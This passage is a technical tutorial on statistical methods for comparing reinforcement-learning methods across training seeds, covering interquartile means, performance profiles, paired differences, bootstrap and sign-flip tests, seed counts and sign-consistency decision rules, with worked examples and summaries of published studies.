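Significance tests can also hide differences between runs when they pool problems across seeds. Xu and colleagues compared majority-vote training with STaR by the number of problems lost for each problem gained. Majority voting had the better ratio with the first seed (0.55 against 0.70) but the worse ratio with the other two (1.53 against 0.74, and 1.33 against 0.45). Pooling the problems from those two seeds into a single test gave p = 0.0076. They did not count this as a finding because three seeds per method are too few to treat the differences between runs as fixed.

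### What the interquartile mean does to a failure

Some summaries remove failed runs by design. The *interquartile mean* (IQM) of the candidate's 20 cells is 66.9, which leaves out the five lowest and the five highest. The failed cell, at 12, is among the five lowest, so it is left out. If the fifth run had scored 53 with the heavy torso, as the baseline's fifth run did, the IQM would still be 66.9. The baseline's IQM is 58.5, so switching from the mean to the IQM raises the candidate's lead from 7.2 to 8.4.

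The candidate may have a higher IQM than the baseline even if one of its runs fails in every environment. If the candidate's fifth run had scored 0 in all four environments, the candidate's pooled average would be 54.2, below the baseline's 56.8, but its IQM would be 64.1, 5.6 points above the baseline's.

Agarwal and colleagues proposed the IQM for a different purpose, to give researchers a stable way to compare algorithms across many tasks with only three to ten runs per task. On Atari, a few games with huge scores often dominate the mean. The median avoids this, but an algorithm could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing its median. Those zeros would make its IQM much lower, so the IQM is more sensitive to failure than the median, which it was mainly meant to replace.

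Agarwal and colleagues compared the stability of these measures by training five algorithms on 26 Atari games, with 100 runs each, and repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the results. The median varied so much that they judged 50 to 100 runs necessary for a reliable value. They also artificially raised one algorithm's scores by 25 per cent. Detecting the gain took 25 runs with the median and far fewer with the IQM.

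"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" also recommends publishing the result of every run and showing the interquartile mean (IQM) alongside *performance profiles*, which display the whole distribution of scores. A paper that follows all of this advice shows its failed runs. Researchers can hide those failures if they report only the IQM and use it to support a claim about robustness.

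In *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024) introduce EWoK, which trains a policy on simulated transitions that lead to bad outcomes more often than usual. They test the policy under noise that differs from the training noise and plot the interquartile mean (IQM) of the scores at each noise level. On simulated walking tasks, the IQM drops less with EWoK than with the standard algorithm. But the IQM ignores the lowest quarter of the scores, so these curves don't show whether EWoK also reduces the number of failed runs.

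Agarwal and colleagues offer another measure that does reflect failures, the *optimality gap*, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. Scores above the target count as meeting it exactly, so good runs cannot offset bad ones. However, the ranking can depend on the target. In the example table, a target of 40 gives an average shortfall of 0.15 for the baseline and 1.4 for the candidate. A target of 50 reverses the order, with 2.45 for the baseline and 1.95 for the candidate, because all five baseline runs score below 50 with weak motors. Testers should therefore set the target in advance, based on what the task requires.

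### Displays that show every run

The simplest display is a plot with one dot per training run. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* plots its 50 seeds this way because a mean could hide different outcomes. On a simulated gene-therapy task, the runs of one comparison method, a form of Q-learning, split into a dense cluster with low returns and a broad range with higher returns. The low-return policies rarely finished the required gene-modification sequence, and 16 of the 50 policies had a cause-completion rate of at most 15 per cent.

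Plotting each run as a dot can also make a result more convincing. On the same paper's traffic task, every run of the proposed method finished with a higher score than every run of three comparison agents, which is stronger evidence than a higher average. But five good runs are still consistent with a substantial failure rate.

A dot usually represents a seed-level score, so it can hide a failure in a single environment. A table with one row per run and one column per environment, like the example table, shows such failures. Larger grids need a colour map or a separate file with all the cells.

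A performance profile summarises a large table without averaging the scores. For each threshold τ, it gives the share of scores above τ:

F(τ) = (1/(S·E)) · Σ_s Σ_e 1[C(s, e) > τ]

The bracket equals 1 if the cell is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. A higher curve is better. For the example table:

| Share of cells above | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 100% | 90% | 45% | 10% |
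| Candidate | 95% | 95% | 65% | 40% |

The candidate has the higher share at 40 and above, but the baseline leads at 20, where the candidate's failed cell lowers the curve.

That failure does not appear in the profile if the tester first averages the runs in each environment. The candidate's average is higher in every environment, so its curve would never be below the baseline's. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using individual runs instead, partly because the profile of averages is a biased estimate of the distribution it is meant to show.

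Even with individual runs, a profile does not show whether several low cells belong to one policy or to different ones. Also, a single cell can change the curve by at most 1/(S·E), which is 5 percentage points here but only 0.2 points with five runs and 100 environments. A second profile of seed-level scores or run minima makes failed runs more visible, because each run then accounts for a fifth of the curve.

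Grooten and colleagues trained racing policies in a driving simulator, with engine power and car mass between 75 and 125 per cent of normal, then tested them on a grid from 50 to 150 per cent. On their map of the results, colours show the average lap time over three seeds, and a black square marks any setting with at least one unfinished lap. The proposed method, SPARC, completed 99.90 per cent of the settings outside the training range, and RMA, an earlier method, completed 99.17 per cent. RMA's failures are concentrated among light cars with powerful engines, but the map does not show whether one training run or several caused them.

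The lap-time averages on the same grid include a penalty for failure. Grooten and colleagues divide each lap time by that of the game's built-in driver and assign unfinished laps a ratio of 2.0. Most ratios are close to 1, so one unfinished lap raises the average about as much as being 1 per cent slower in 100 settings. A larger penalty would make failures count more, and leaving out unfinished laps would exclude failures from the average. Grooten and colleagues also report the completion rate separately, so readers can judge both speed and failures.

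A compact plot can also show a band from the lowest run to the highest, with a line for the mean. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) uses such bands for walking tests on a physical robot, with three training seeds per method. Unlike in training, the robot had modified feet and extra batteries and walked on a soft mat. The robot collapsed for all three seeds with domain randomisation. Performance varied between seeds with ERFI, an earlier perturbation method, and was stable for all three with the proposed method. The band shows the worst value at each moment, but a reader cannot follow an individual run through it.

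Bad luck in testing can also produce a low score on any of these displays. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested policies that imitate human demonstrations on a low-cost robot arm. When the researchers tested the same trained policies twice, the number of successes differed by an average of 2.0 out of 10, and 40 of 120 placements changed between success and failure. For one type of policy, seed 0 had 19 successes in 50 attempts, while every other seed had 27 or 28. The paper treats this as weak evidence of a worse initialisation because the researchers singled out that seed after seeing the data.

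Retesting a run on fresh episodes, as for a worst-case return, can show whether a low score comes from failed training or bad luck in testing. In the example table, one of the candidate's runs scores 12 with the heavy torso, while the other four average 66.5. If a cell has a standard error of 4.5 points, as in the earlier hypothetical example, the score of 12 is about twelve standard errors below that average, far more than testing luck would explain.

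None of these displays helps if researchers report only their best result. Agarwal and colleagues found papers that reported the maximum score reached during training or across several runs. When they scored an older algorithm this way, its result rose far above a newer algorithm's published score, which was calculated by the same rule. Their comparison without maximums strongly supported the older algorithm.

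### Similar training scores, different behaviour under shift

Training performance may not reveal failed runs, because a policy can do well in training and still fail under shift. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that perform equally well on new data from the training domain. In one experiment, 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds had nearly the same accuracy on the standard test images, with a standard deviation of 0.001. On pixelated images, the standard deviation was 0.024.

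This reasoning about supervised image classifiers also applies to reinforcement learning. Reward in the nominal environment depends only on what a policy does in the states it reaches there. Two training runs can therefore produce policies that walk differently but earn the same return on ordinary floors, even if one policy would fall on a slippery floor.

In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to insert a peg into a hole and found that different seeds produced different strategies. Some policies turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation, but it required precise timing and often failed on the real robot, where the gripper behaved slightly differently.

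*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such differences as a general problem. It notes that policies with similar final returns can behave differently and therefore vary in robustness and in how they fail. It proposes changing the training algorithm so that runs produce more consistent behaviour as well as a high return.

Even policies that act identically in the training environment can act differently in other environments. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) collected policies that visited the same states and took the same actions but relied on different features. Under distribution shift, ensembles of these policies were more robust than individual ones. An ensemble can behave differently from its members only if they sometimes disagree, so the policies must have acted differently after the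 shift.

Training signals can improve while a model is failing. Xu and colleagues also trained their language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority vote. All three seeds eventually collapsed into endless repetition. Between two updates in one seed, the majority vote's accuracy rose from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent, while the share of test answers cut off at the length limit rose from 47 to 96 per cent.

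Yin and colleagues deal with unreliable seeds by training several policies, testing each in simulation with random noise added to its actions, and keeping the one with the highest success rate. They report that success under this noise correlates well with performance on the real robot. This helps someone who needs one working policy, but the selected policy's results do not show how well a typical training run performs.

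Selecting among trained policies may be common in robotics. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) reports that researchers usually test policies with high simulated rewards on the real robot and keep one that works, although the paper found no publication that explicitly addresses this step. If the results include only the selected policy, no summary or display can show the failed runs. Researchers who select a policy should therefore state how many runs they trained, how they chose among them and how the rejected policies performed.

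## Comparing two methods across training seeds

For mean returns, a tester can average each method and then subtract, or subtract first and then average, and the result is the same. For worst-case returns, the order matters. Let A(e) and B(e) be the candidate's and the baseline's average return in environment e. The *difference of worst cases* is

min_e A(e) − min_e B(e)

and the *worst difference* is

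min_e [A(e) − B(e)]

In the example table, both methods have their lowest average over runs when the motors are weak, so the difference of worst cases is the gap under that condition, +12.8. The worst difference is +0.6, the candidate's smallest gain, which occurs with the heavy torso.

Someone who uses neither method needs the difference of worst cases, because it shows which method has the higher worst-case return. An operator who already runs the baseline may care more about the worst difference, which shows whether switching would lower the return in any environment. If the baseline earns 50 and 90 in two environments and its replacement earns 55 and 60, the worst-case return rises by 5 points, but the return in the second environment falls by 30.

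The worst difference is never the larger of the two. If f is the candidate's worst environment, then

min_e [A(e) − B(e)] ≤ A(f) − B(f) ≤ min_e A(e) − min_e B(e)

because A(f) is the candidate's minimum and B(f) is at least the baseline's. A candidate that loses nowhere therefore also has a floor at least as high as the baseline's, but a higher floor does not rule out losses.

Like the worst-case return itself, both quantities depend on when the tester averages over runs.

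| | Average over runs first | Minimum in each run, then average | Lowest single value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Difference of worst cases | +12.8 | +3.2 | −26 |
| Worst difference | +0.6 | −0.4 | −41 |

Test noise makes a measured minimum too low on average. If both methods have equally noisy cells in equally hard environments, this bias cancels in the difference of worst cases. It does not cancel in the worst difference, which is a single minimum over differences that contain the noise of both methods. Suppose two methods have the same true return in ten equally hard environments, and each cell has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 5. The expected difference of worst cases is 0, while the expected worst difference is −10.9. A tester who finds a negative worst difference should retest that environment with fresh episodes before concluding that the candidate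 is worse there.

### What pairing can and cannot remove

The −41 in the table is the candidate's fifth result minus the baseline's fifth. If the candidate's fifth run were paired with the baseline's second instead, the difference would be −45. Whether pairing is meaningful depends on what the two runs share.

A *paired difference* is the candidate's score minus the baseline's for the same seed index and the same test conditions. The average of S paired differences has variance

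(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρ·σ_A·σ_B)/S

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores between runs, and ρ is the correlation between paired scores. Pairing makes the comparison more precise only if ρ is positive.

Testing every policy with the same starting positions and noise usually makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually easy set of episodes raises both methods' averages and largely cancels out of the difference. For example, suppose each policy's episode returns have a standard deviation of 20. If two policies' returns on the same episode have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their difference falls from 800 to 400, which is as good as doubling the number of episodes. The benefit shrinks if the policies behave very differently, since the same push may hit one robot in mid-stride and the other standing still.

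Sharing a training seed helps only if a seed that is lucky for one method tends to be lucky for the other. There is little reason to expect this of unrelated algorithms. If their networks have different shapes, or if they draw random numbers in a different order, the same seed produces unrelated initial weights and exploration. Agarwal and colleagues note that fixing the seed may not even control all the randomness within one method, because calculations on graphics processors can vary between runs. The two methods' results are more likely to be correlated when the candidate is a small modification of the baseline or when the seed also determines the task.

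In the example table, the correlation between the two methods' seed-level scores is about −0.04. The paired differences have a standard deviation of 8.50, almost the same as the 8.47 expected from independent runs, so pairing does not reduce the standard error. Pairing can also widen the interval slightly, because a t interval multiplies the standard error by 2.78 for five pairs but by 2.31 for two independent groups of five with equal variances. With five runs per method, the correlation must exceed about 0.3 before pairing typically gives a narrower interval.

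Using the same seeds in every paper would not solve the problem either. Agarwal and colleagues object that fixed seeds don't show whether an algorithm would do well with others, and that they might favour some algorithms.

### Analysing five paired differences

The paired differences in mean shifted return are 11, 11, 11, 11 and −8, with a mean of 7.2 and a standard deviation of 8.5. Three common procedures lead to different conclusions about how uncertain that mean is.

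**The t interval** treats the differences as independent draws from a normal distribution. Its 95 per cent version is

7.2 ± 2.776 · 8.5/√5

which runs from −3.4 to 17.8. The multiplier would be 1.96 if the tester knew the true standard deviation. It is larger here because five runs give only a rough estimate of it.

**The percentile bootstrap** repeatedly draws samples of five, with replacement, from the observed differences. Its interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the sample means. Since four of the differences are equal, each sample's mean depends only on how many times −8 is drawn, and the probability of each mean can be calculated exactly.

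| Times −8 is drawn | Probability | Mean difference |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 32.8% | 11.0 |
| 1 | 41.0% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 5.1% | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −4.2 |
| 5 | 0.03% | −8.0 |

The resulting interval is −0.4 to 11.0. This procedure assumes that the five differences are representative of all possible runs, but not that they are normally distributed.

**The sign-flip test** gives a p-value instead of an interval. If the two methods were equivalent, their labels within each pair would be interchangeable, so each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. With differences of size 11, 11, 11, 11 and 8, there are 32 possible combinations of signs. Four of them give a mean at least as far from zero as 7.2: all plus, all minus, the observed combination, and the observed combination with every sign reversed. The exact two-sided p-value is 4/32, or 0.125. This test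 takes the size of each difference into account, unlike a rule that only counts signs.

With five pairs, the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, however large and consistent the gains are, so a result below 0.05 requires at least six pairs. The t interval, by contrast, narrows as the differences become more alike. If the fifth difference had also been 11, the standard deviation would have been zero and the interval would have had no width, which is not credible after five runs.

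### Why the results differ

The t interval is symmetric by construction, so when the failed run inflates the standard deviation, the interval widens equally in both directions. Its upper end is 17.8, although no run gained more than 11 points. The bootstrap interval cannot go beyond the observed values, so its upper end is 11.0 and it extends further towards the failed run.

The bootstrap interval is also narrower because it does not adjust for the small sample. Its implied standard error is 3.4, compared with 3.8 for the t interval, and it has no equivalent of the t interval's increase in critical value from 1.96 to 2.776.

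Neither procedure can account for a type of failure that did not occur in the sampled runs. Suppose the candidate gains 11 points in 80 per cent of runs and loses 8 in the rest, so that its true average gain is 7.2. About a third of five-run experiments would contain no failures, so all five differences would be 11 and both intervals would shrink to that value, missing the true average. Under these assumptions, a nominal 95 per cent t interval contains the true average only about 67 per cent of the time. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, a tutorial on significance tests for reinforcement learning, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) likewise note that the distribution of an algorithm's results may have several peaks rather than a bell shape.

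A low p-value from the sign-flip test is evidence that the two methods differ, but does not by itself show that one has a higher mean. If a candidate gains 2 points in 90 per cent of runs and loses 18 in the rest, its average gain is zero. But there is a 35 per cent chance that ten training seeds include no losses, and the p-value is then 2/1,024.

The p-value can depend heavily on the choice of test. One unpaired test pools all ten seed-level scores from the example table and considers each of the 252 ways to divide them into two groups of five. The group means differ by at least 7.2 points in 12 of these, which gives a p-value of 0.048. Four candidate runs score above every baseline run, and this test takes full account of that because it does not pair each run with another. Welch's t-test, which also treats the groups as independent but allows them to have different variances, gives a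 p-value of about 0.13.

A tester who chose among these tests after seeing the data could report either a significant or an insignificant result. The low p-value also does not establish a higher mean, because the methods clearly differ in spread. The five differences are more informative than any of the p-values. They show a consistent gain in four runs and a failure in one, but the failure rate remains almost unknown.

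The same procedures apply to any seed-level score. The paired differences between the run minima are 11, 10, 12, 12 and −29, with a mean of 3.2. The t interval for the mean difference is −19.2 to 25.6, and the sign-flip p-value is 0.75, so the evidence for an advantage in worst-case return is much weaker than for an advantage in mean return.

The difference between the lowest environment averages, +12.8, isn't an average of seed-level scores, so it needs another approach. The tester can bootstrap whole runs and find the worst environment again in each resample.

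### Probability of improvement

The average difference can be positive because of a few large gains. The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a random run of the candidate scores higher than a random run of the baseline:

P(X > Y)

Here X and Y are the seed-level scores of the two runs. If the runs are independent, the tester can estimate this probability by comparing every candidate run with every baseline run. In the example table, four candidate runs beat all five baseline runs and the fifth beats none, so the estimate is 20 of 25 comparisons, or 80 per cent.

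For a benchmark with several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues calculate this probability for each task and average the results. The candidate's probability is 80 per cent each with low friction, high friction and the heavy torso, and 100 per cent with weak motors, so the average is 85 per cent if each shifted environment counts as a task.

Agarwal and colleagues used this measure to check published claims on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that tests generalisation to new levels. Using ten runs per game, they estimated the probability that each algorithm improved on the one it was claimed to beat. Several of these probabilities were only 50 to 70 per cent, and the probability that UCB-DrAC improved on PLR was 40 to 50 per cent.

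Agarwal and colleagues point out that the probability of improvement does not account for the size of gains and losses. The candidate's probability would still be 80 per cent if its fifth run had scored 0 in every environment, although its mean shifted return would then be below the baseline's. A method that gains a tenth of a point in every run could have a probability close to 100 per cent. The measure is therefore most useful when reported with the average difference. A large average gain with a probability near 50 per cent suggests that a minority of runs produced most of the gain.

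### How many seeds

Researchers first studied tests for a single comparison and later simulated whole benchmarks. In their tutorial, Colas and colleagues compare two algorithms on HalfCheetah, with five seeds each. Welch's t-test gave a p-value of 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference in return ran from 259 to 1,564. Both tests indicated a real difference, but Colas and colleagues state that the two algorithms perform the same.

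Even when all its assumptions hold, a test at the 5 per cent level produces a false positive like this in one of every twenty comparisons of equivalent methods, on average. The chance of at least one such error grows with the number of comparisons. Colas and colleagues mention the Bonferroni correction as one remedy, which divides the 5 per cent level by the number of tests.

A test can also miss a real difference. Its *power* is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size. For paired differences that follow a normal distribution, the number of pairs that gives 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level is roughly

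n ≈ 7.8 · (σ/δ)² + 2

where δ is the true average difference and σ the standard deviation of the differences. With the values from the example table, 7.2 and 8.5, the formula gives 13 pairs. Detecting a gain half as large would take about 46.

These figures are rough because five runs give only an imprecise estimate of σ. Under the same normal assumption, the 95 per cent interval for σ is about 5 to 24, so the number of pairs needed to detect a 7.2-point gain could be anywhere from about 6 to over 90. A tester can use the first few runs to estimate roughly how many pairs are needed, but should fix the final number before looking at the results, because adding seeds until a test gives a significant result increases the rate of false positives.

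In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues tested the *coverage* of bootstrap intervals, or how often they contain the true value. They treated 200 runs of an algorithm called DER on 26 Atari games as the truth, drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs, and calculated a 95 per cent interval from each set. Percentile intervals had good coverage with ten or more runs but were too narrow with three.

That experiment has 260 independent scores, from ten runs per game, while a robustness test with ten policies has only ten independent units. Agarwal and colleagues warn that bootstrap intervals are less useful for a single task with few runs.

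With three paired differences, one resample in 27 consists of three copies of the lowest difference. This is more than 2.5 per cent of resamples, so the 95 per cent interval runs from the lowest difference to the highest. The interval misses the true mean whenever the three differences are all above it or all below it. If the distribution is symmetric, this happens a quarter of the time, so the coverage is 75 per cent. For normally distributed differences, the coverage is roughly 85 per cent with five pairs and 90 per cent with ten.

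*Position*, a 2024 critique of benchmarking, concludes that a benchmark needs a much higher number of seeds, at least 100 for every pair of algorithm and environment. It tests eight algorithms on fourteen classic environments and treats the results of about 334,000 runs per pair as the truth. It then draws 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes from these runs and checks whether the bootstrap intervals contain the true aggregate scores. When environments are weighted equally, the intervals miss the true scores at the intended rate of 5 per cent only at around 100 seeds.

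That number depends on the set-up. The caption of the paper's plot gives 10, 50 or 100 seeds, depending on how the results are weighted. A dataset also counts as a failure if any of the eight algorithms' intervals misses its true value, so each interval must be far more reliable than in a comparison of two methods. The experiment therefore uses very extreme bootstrap percentiles, which are hard to estimate well from small samples.

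Valid intervals can still be too wide to separate the algorithms. At 100 seeds, their average width was 0.150 on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. *Position* also finds that it takes many more seeds to separate algorithms with similar performance than algorithms that are far apart. Because running that many seeds is often impractical, it recommends experiments that test how an algorithm works in addition to benchmarks that rank it.

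The number of seeds needed depends on the comparison. Five runs can be enough to detect a very large difference, but not to show that failures are rare. For the example table, twenty runs per method would be a reasonable next step, because a method that fails in one run out of five on average would have about a 1 per cent chance of showing no failures.

### Three protocols from 2026

Recent experiments differ widely in what they repeat. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) trains each method with 20 independent seeds. The agent sees a row of 32 binary cells, flips one cell per step, and tries to set them all to zero. After every flip, a hidden rule updates the whole row. The shifted environments use 30 rules that do not occur in training.

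Pan averages the last three evaluations of each training run into one score, then bootstraps the 20 scores with 2,000 resamples, so the unit of resampling is the training run.

| Method | Success under new rules | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.046 to 0.050 |
| DQN with altered observations (RAD) | 0.056 | 0.055 to 0.058 |
| PPO | 0.042 | 0.040 to 0.044 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 0.040 | 0.038 to 0.042 |

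Pan gives intervals for each method but not for the differences between methods. Readers can approximate the half-width for a difference by taking the square root of the sum of the two methods' squared half-widths. This gives RAD a gain of about 0.008 ± 0.003 over plain DQN, and domain randomisation a change of −0.002 ± 0.003 in PPO's success. RAD's gain is clear, but domain randomisation could either help or hurt.

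Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor substitute for calculating an interval for the difference. Intervals of 10 ± 2 and 13 ± 2 overlap, but if the runs are independent, the interval for the difference is 3 ± 2.8, which excludes zero. Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating this interval when the separate intervals overlap.

Pan pairs the scores when measuring the drop from training rules to new rules, because both scores come from the same policy. For DQN, the drop is 0.026, with an interval from 0.024 to 0.027. All these intervals describe variation between training runs on one fixed list of 30 test rules, 22 of which produce chaotic behaviour. They do not cover variation from the choice of rules, which Pan examines separately with five different splits.

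Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, compare their method, ODRB, with a baseline on ten paired seeds. ODRB trains policies for two-player games in which the transition rule may differ from the one seen in training. The baseline is the same program with its robustness term switched off. The score is the worst-case return, which they could calculate exactly or almost exactly because the games are small, so random variation in testing has little effect on it.

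The main comparison shows how much pairing can help. The baseline has an average worst-case return of 0.230 ± 0.088, and ODRB has 0.239 ± 0.089. If the runs were independent, the interval around the difference would be roughly ±0.12, too wide to detect a gain of 0.009. The paired t interval is 0.0007 to 0.0182, which excludes zero. These widths imply a correlation above 0.99 between the two methods' scores. Zhou and Wei pair the runs by environment seed, and the seed probably determines how high a return either method can achieve.

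Zhou and Wei tested two settings of ODRB against the baseline, so they adjusted the sign-flip p-values with *Holm's procedure*, which multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next smallest by m − 1, and so on. For the main setting, 24 of the 1,024 sign combinations are at least as extreme as the observed one, which gives a p-value of 0.0234 before the correction and 0.0469 after it. The second setting has an average gain of 0.0065 and a corrected p-value of 0.0977. They had picked that setting after seeing its worst-case returns, which would tend to make its result look better than it is, but the result is still inconclusive.

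Zhou and Wei also report all ten paired differences, which are more informative than the p-value. Three seeds account for over 80 per cent of the total gain, and four of the others have differences within 0.002 of zero. The median gain is 0.0035, compared with a mean of 0.0094. ODRB therefore seems to help noticeably in some games and hardly at all in others. Zhou and Wei added the tests after reviewer feedback and describe them as small-sample evidence.

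*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) uses the most seeds of the three, with 30 per condition, but these are evaluation seeds. The experiment starts with a controller that steers a simulated walking robot from camera images. Additional networks then correct the controller's actions when the robot has a heavier torso. Zhao trained the controller with a single training seed and does not report training the correction networks more than once.

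Each evaluation seed gives one episode with the corrections and one without them, under the same conditions. The average gain is 5.25 points (bootstrap interval 2.12 to 8.61) with three times the normal torso mass and 5.95 points (2.81 to 9.14) with five times the mass. On another 30 evaluation seeds, the gains are 6.91 and 8.08 points.

These results are good evidence that the trained corrections help this controller in new episodes. An earlier version of the corrections showed no consistent gain in the same test, so the 30 seeds helped rule out luck in the episodes. But the intervals come from only one independent training run, so they do not support a claim about the method in general. Another controller might fail differently under a heavy torso, and another training run might produce worse corrections.

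The gains are also small in practical terms. Without corrections, the robot averages about 26 points with the heavier torsos, while the same type of controller earns over 900 under a friction change that barely affects it.

The paper seems to compute "P(improve)" in two different ways, and neither gives the probability that retraining the method would produce an improvement. For the walking robot with heavier torsos, the values of 0.67 to 0.83 are consistent with the share of the 30 evaluation seeds on which the corrections helped. For a second robot, the values match one minus the p-value and reach 1.00, which suggests that they are the share of bootstrap resamples with a positive average gain. That share approaches 1 as the number of episodes grows, even if the corrections help in only slightly more than half of the episodes.

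To test the method itself, a researcher could train ten controllers from different seeds, train corrections for each, and run every controller with and without its corrections on the same 30 evaluation seeds. Averaging over the episodes would give ten paired differences, one per training run. Pairing would probably work well here because both versions contain the same trained controller.

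## Sign consistency across seeds as a decision rule

A simpler way to compare two methods is to count the training seeds in which the candidate beats the baseline. A *sign rule* turns this count into a decision. If D(s) is the paired difference for seed s, candidate minus baseline, the rule accepts the candidate when

#{s : D(s) > m} ≥ k

The sign rule requires at least k of the n differences to exceed a minimum margin m, which is usually zero. The *unanimity rule* is the case where k equals n.

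The differences can come from any seed-level score, so the tester has to specify the score as well as k, n and m. In the example table, the candidate wins four of five pairs on both mean shifted return and the run minimum, so it passes a four-of-five rule on either score but fails the unanimity rule.

### Ties and margins

Continuous returns rarely tie, but success counts from a few episodes often do. The rule above treats a tie as a failure to win. The *sign test*, the standard statistical test that uses only signs, drops tied pairs instead.

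How ties are counted can change the conclusion. *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark outside reinforcement learning, tests whether language models can recover research ideas from bibliographies of earlier work. A system of several cooperating agents beat the best single model on 343 papers, lost on 160 and tied on 140. Without the ties, it won 343 of 503 comparisons, and the two-sided p-value is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If ties count against it, it won 343 of 643, barely more than half, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.05. Dropping ties, as the sign test does, shows whether wins outnumber losses, while the stricter count shows whether the system wins more than half the time. Someone who would have to pay extra for the new system should probably prefer the stricter count.

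Dropping ties also shrinks samples that are already small. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that supply rewards or choose moves for agents learning Connect Four. It applies the sign test to training seeds and reports ties separately. In one comparison, the three seeds gave differences of −10, −20 and 0 percentage points. Dropping the tie leaves two pairs, and two matching signs give a two-sided p-value of 0.5.

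A positive margin stops tiny gains from counting as wins, but it makes the rule harder to pass. If a method's median gain equals the margin, each seed has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding it, and the method passes a five-seed unanimity rule in only 3 per cent of experiments. *Two Routes to the Middle* (2026), a paper on continual learning outside reinforcement learning, notes a milder version of this problem, in which rules that require an estimate to cross a threshold can have a power of at most 50 per cent.

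### How often a rule passes by chance

Suppose the candidate is equally likely to win or lose each pair, the pairs are independent and there are no ties. The number of wins X then follows a binomial distribution:

P(X ≥ k) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ_{i=k}^{n} C(n, i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n pairs are wins. For the unanimity rule, the sum has a single term, so the probability is 1/2ⁿ.

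| Rule | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 of 3 | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 10.9% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 4.1% |

The one-sided value applies if the tester decided in advance that only the candidate could be accepted. If the tester would have declared either method the winner, the chance of a false verdict doubles.

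With three seeds, no sign rule has an error rate below 12.5 per cent. With five, the rate falls below 5 per cent only if the rule requires all five signs to agree and the test is one-sided. Chen and colleagues train three seeds per method, instead of their usual five, for robots in the Isaac Lab simulator, but test each policy for 128 episodes per condition. The additional episodes make each sign more reliable, but there are still only three signs. The sign-flip test also takes account of the size of each difference, but has the same minimum p-value. With the seven seeds used in *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026), that minimum is 0.0156 two-sided.

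Correcting for multiple comparisons further raises the number of seeds required. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains language models by reinforcement learning with random rewards and uses sign tests to check whether scores rise more often than they fall. It applies Holm's correction to a family of 150 such tests, so the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/150, or about 0.00033, for any result to be significant. A two-sided sign test needs at least 13 seeds to reach that threshold, even if they all agree.

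The binomial formula also requires the tester to fix n in advance. Suppose a tester adds one seed at a time and stops as soon as the one-sided p-value is 5 per cent or lower. A candidate with an even chance of winning each pair then has a 9.9 per cent chance of being accepted by the twentieth seed. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulates the same mistake for a program that decides whether to promote a new robot policy. One of the tests it uses is McNemar's, which amounts to a sign test on the episodes where one policy succeeds and the other fails. Checking that test after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200, gave a false-promotion rate of 16.1 per cent. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of language-model pretraining, guards against this mistake with a registered rule that forbids adding seeds after reading a verdict.

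Comparisons may not be independent when testers combine runs in every possible way. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) pairs game-playing models from different levels, with five seeds on each side. In a control comparison, the difference was positive in all 25 combinations. The paper says that these are not independent replications, because the combinations share models. At most five can be chosen so that no two have a model in common. The probability of getting 25 heads in 25 fair coin tosses, about 3 in 100 million, therefore doesn't apply here.

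The count can also depend on an arbitrary pairing. If three candidate runs score 60, 70 and 80, and the baseline runs score 55, 65 and 75, the candidate wins all three pairs in that order. If the baseline runs had come in the order 65, 75 and 55, it would win only one. Neither order is more meaningful when runs with the same seed number share nothing else across the two methods. Requiring the candidate's lowest run to beat the baseline's highest is stricter and doesn't depend on the pairing. If the methods are equivalent and all runs are independent, this happens by chance in 1 of 20 experiments with three runs per method and in 1 of 252 with five.

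### What a row of wins establishes

The sign test is a test of whether the candidate wins more often than it loses, not of whether its average gain is positive. A candidate that gains 1 point in 80 per cent of runs and loses 10 in the rest has an average loss of 1.2 points, yet it passes a five-seed unanimity rule in 33 per cent of experiments. These passes are correct results for the sign test, because the candidate does win more often than it loses.

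A row of wins also does not show that losses are absent. If the candidate loses a share q of all pairs, the chance of n wins in n pairs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

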